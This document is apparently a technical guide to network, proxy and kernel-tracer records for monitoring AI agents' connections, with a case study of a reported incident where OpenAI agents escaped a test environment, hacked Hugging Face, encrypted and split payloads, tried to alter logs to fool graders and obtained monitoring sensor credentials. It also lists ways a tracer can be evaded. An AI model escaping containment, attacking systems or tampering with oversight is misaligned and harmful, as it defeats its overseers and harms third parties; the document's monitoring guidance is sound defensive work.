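The source ports match those in the flow records, so the operator can join the two sets of records exactly. The second line supports the idea that the SSH connection was a Git push. The process number in the third line can help the operator find the command in the agent's transcript that started the script. This record would also have included the connection from the database script that a developer excluded from Claude Code's sandbox on Linux, because the kernel handles connections from both sandboxed and unsandboxed commands.

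Process-level records help most when several agents share an address, or when ordinary background software also makes direct connections. They can also include connection attempts that the firewall dropped, which helps when the firewall doesn't keep logs.

These records still omit everything sent inside the connection. The third line would be the same if the script had read only one row. The program name can be uninformative (`python3` could be running anything), and a process can change its own name. For traffic that goes through the proxy, the recorded destination is the proxy's address, so the operator needs the proxy's log to find the real destination.

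A tracer can miss connections as well:

- It may cover only TCP. A program can send UDP packets without first connecting the socket, so the tracer has to watch the sending functions too.
- An agent can ask a program that is already running, such as a browser or a background service, to make the connection. The record then names that program.
- Under heavy load, the kernel may produce events faster than the tracer can read them, and some are lost.

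A tracer on the host can monitor programs inside containers, because containers share the host's kernel. A virtual machine, such as the one Docker Sandboxes uses, has its own kernel, so its programs' traffic appears, from the host, to come from the software that runs the virtual machine. The operator can put a tracer inside the virtual machine. If the agent has administrator rights there, it could stop the tracer, so the tracer should send its records out immediately, and the operator should treat a sudden stop in the records as a warning.

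### Records in the OpenAI and Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of an internal test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In August, OpenAI published its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. The report contains no single list of evidence, but it mentions several kinds of record in the course of the story:

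| Record | What it contributed |
|---|---|
| Alerts from security monitoring | A port sweep on June 27 and unusual identity-related API calls on July 19 |
| Preserved storage from Artifactory, an internal server for software packages | OpenAI kept a copy when it took the compromised server offline |
| Requests through WebCache, an internal service for reaching web content | Times and destinations, including the first write to an outside platform on May 26 |
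| Model rollouts and chains of thought | The agents' actions and written reasoning, from millions of runs |
| Files from an account at another company | Credentials that OpenAI could compare with Hugging Face's findings |

WebCache is the closest thing in the report to a forward proxy. The timeline dates individual requests through it to the minute and describes what they did, such as creating a repository, so OpenAI had something like a request-level record of that traffic. Entries about Artifactory include HTTP methods and status codes, which suggests that its request logs survived too, although the report doesn't name them.

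The report doesn't mention flow records, packet captures or DNS logs, so it's unclear whether OpenAI had them. It also doesn't describe comparing a proxy's log with an independent network record. Artifactory became the agents' main route to the internet, so a comparison that covered only the sandboxes' own addresses would probably have missed that traffic. To catch such traffic, the operator has to include every internal server that can make outside requests for a sandbox.

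More network evidence might not have led to a faster response. Responders traced the June 27 alert about network activity to the evaluation but decided not to stop the run. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, which cites the report, an internal team had also noticed in May that agents were reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to. The alert that started the successful investigation came on July 19, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

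OpenAI linked the two cases by comparing its findings with those of the victim, Hugging Face. On July 20, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials in the files from the outside account, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after its own investigation. Hugging Face had also found the hostname of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same outside account.

The Record, a news site, reports that Hugging Face logged more than 17,000 attack events. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it reconstructed the agent's actions from logs on a code sandbox the agent had used, and matched these to shell commands and its own platform logs. The agent's logs were valuable evidence, and Hugging Face could check them against its platform logs.

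The agent had also split payloads into pieces and encrypted them, and Hugging Face used AI models to decipher most of these. Even with TLS interception, a record of the traffic's content would have contained unreadable pieces, because the agent encrypted the data before it reached the connection.

Since the incident, OpenAI has been expanding its monitoring:

- **Network:** controls that detect attempts to get around the restrictions, with checks on approved connections for intrusions, stolen data and unusual volumes.
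- **Platform:** a common baseline for all research environments that covers networking, identity systems and administrative activity.
- **Hosts:** additional sensors that look for unusual workloads and programs gaining higher privileges.
- **Model behavior:** automated review of reasoning and tool actions during training and evaluations, with a goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes of a concerning sign.

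OpenAI claims that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI gives no test results, and it now knows what to look for.

These records also need protection from the agents. According to the report, some models tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs to fool automated graders, though none of the attempts OpenAI observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors read. On July 19, agents obtained credentials for sensors belonging to OpenAI's security monitoring tool. The report doesn't say whether the agents used these credentials. It also doesn't say whether the new networking baseline includes flow records or how long OpenAI will keep them.
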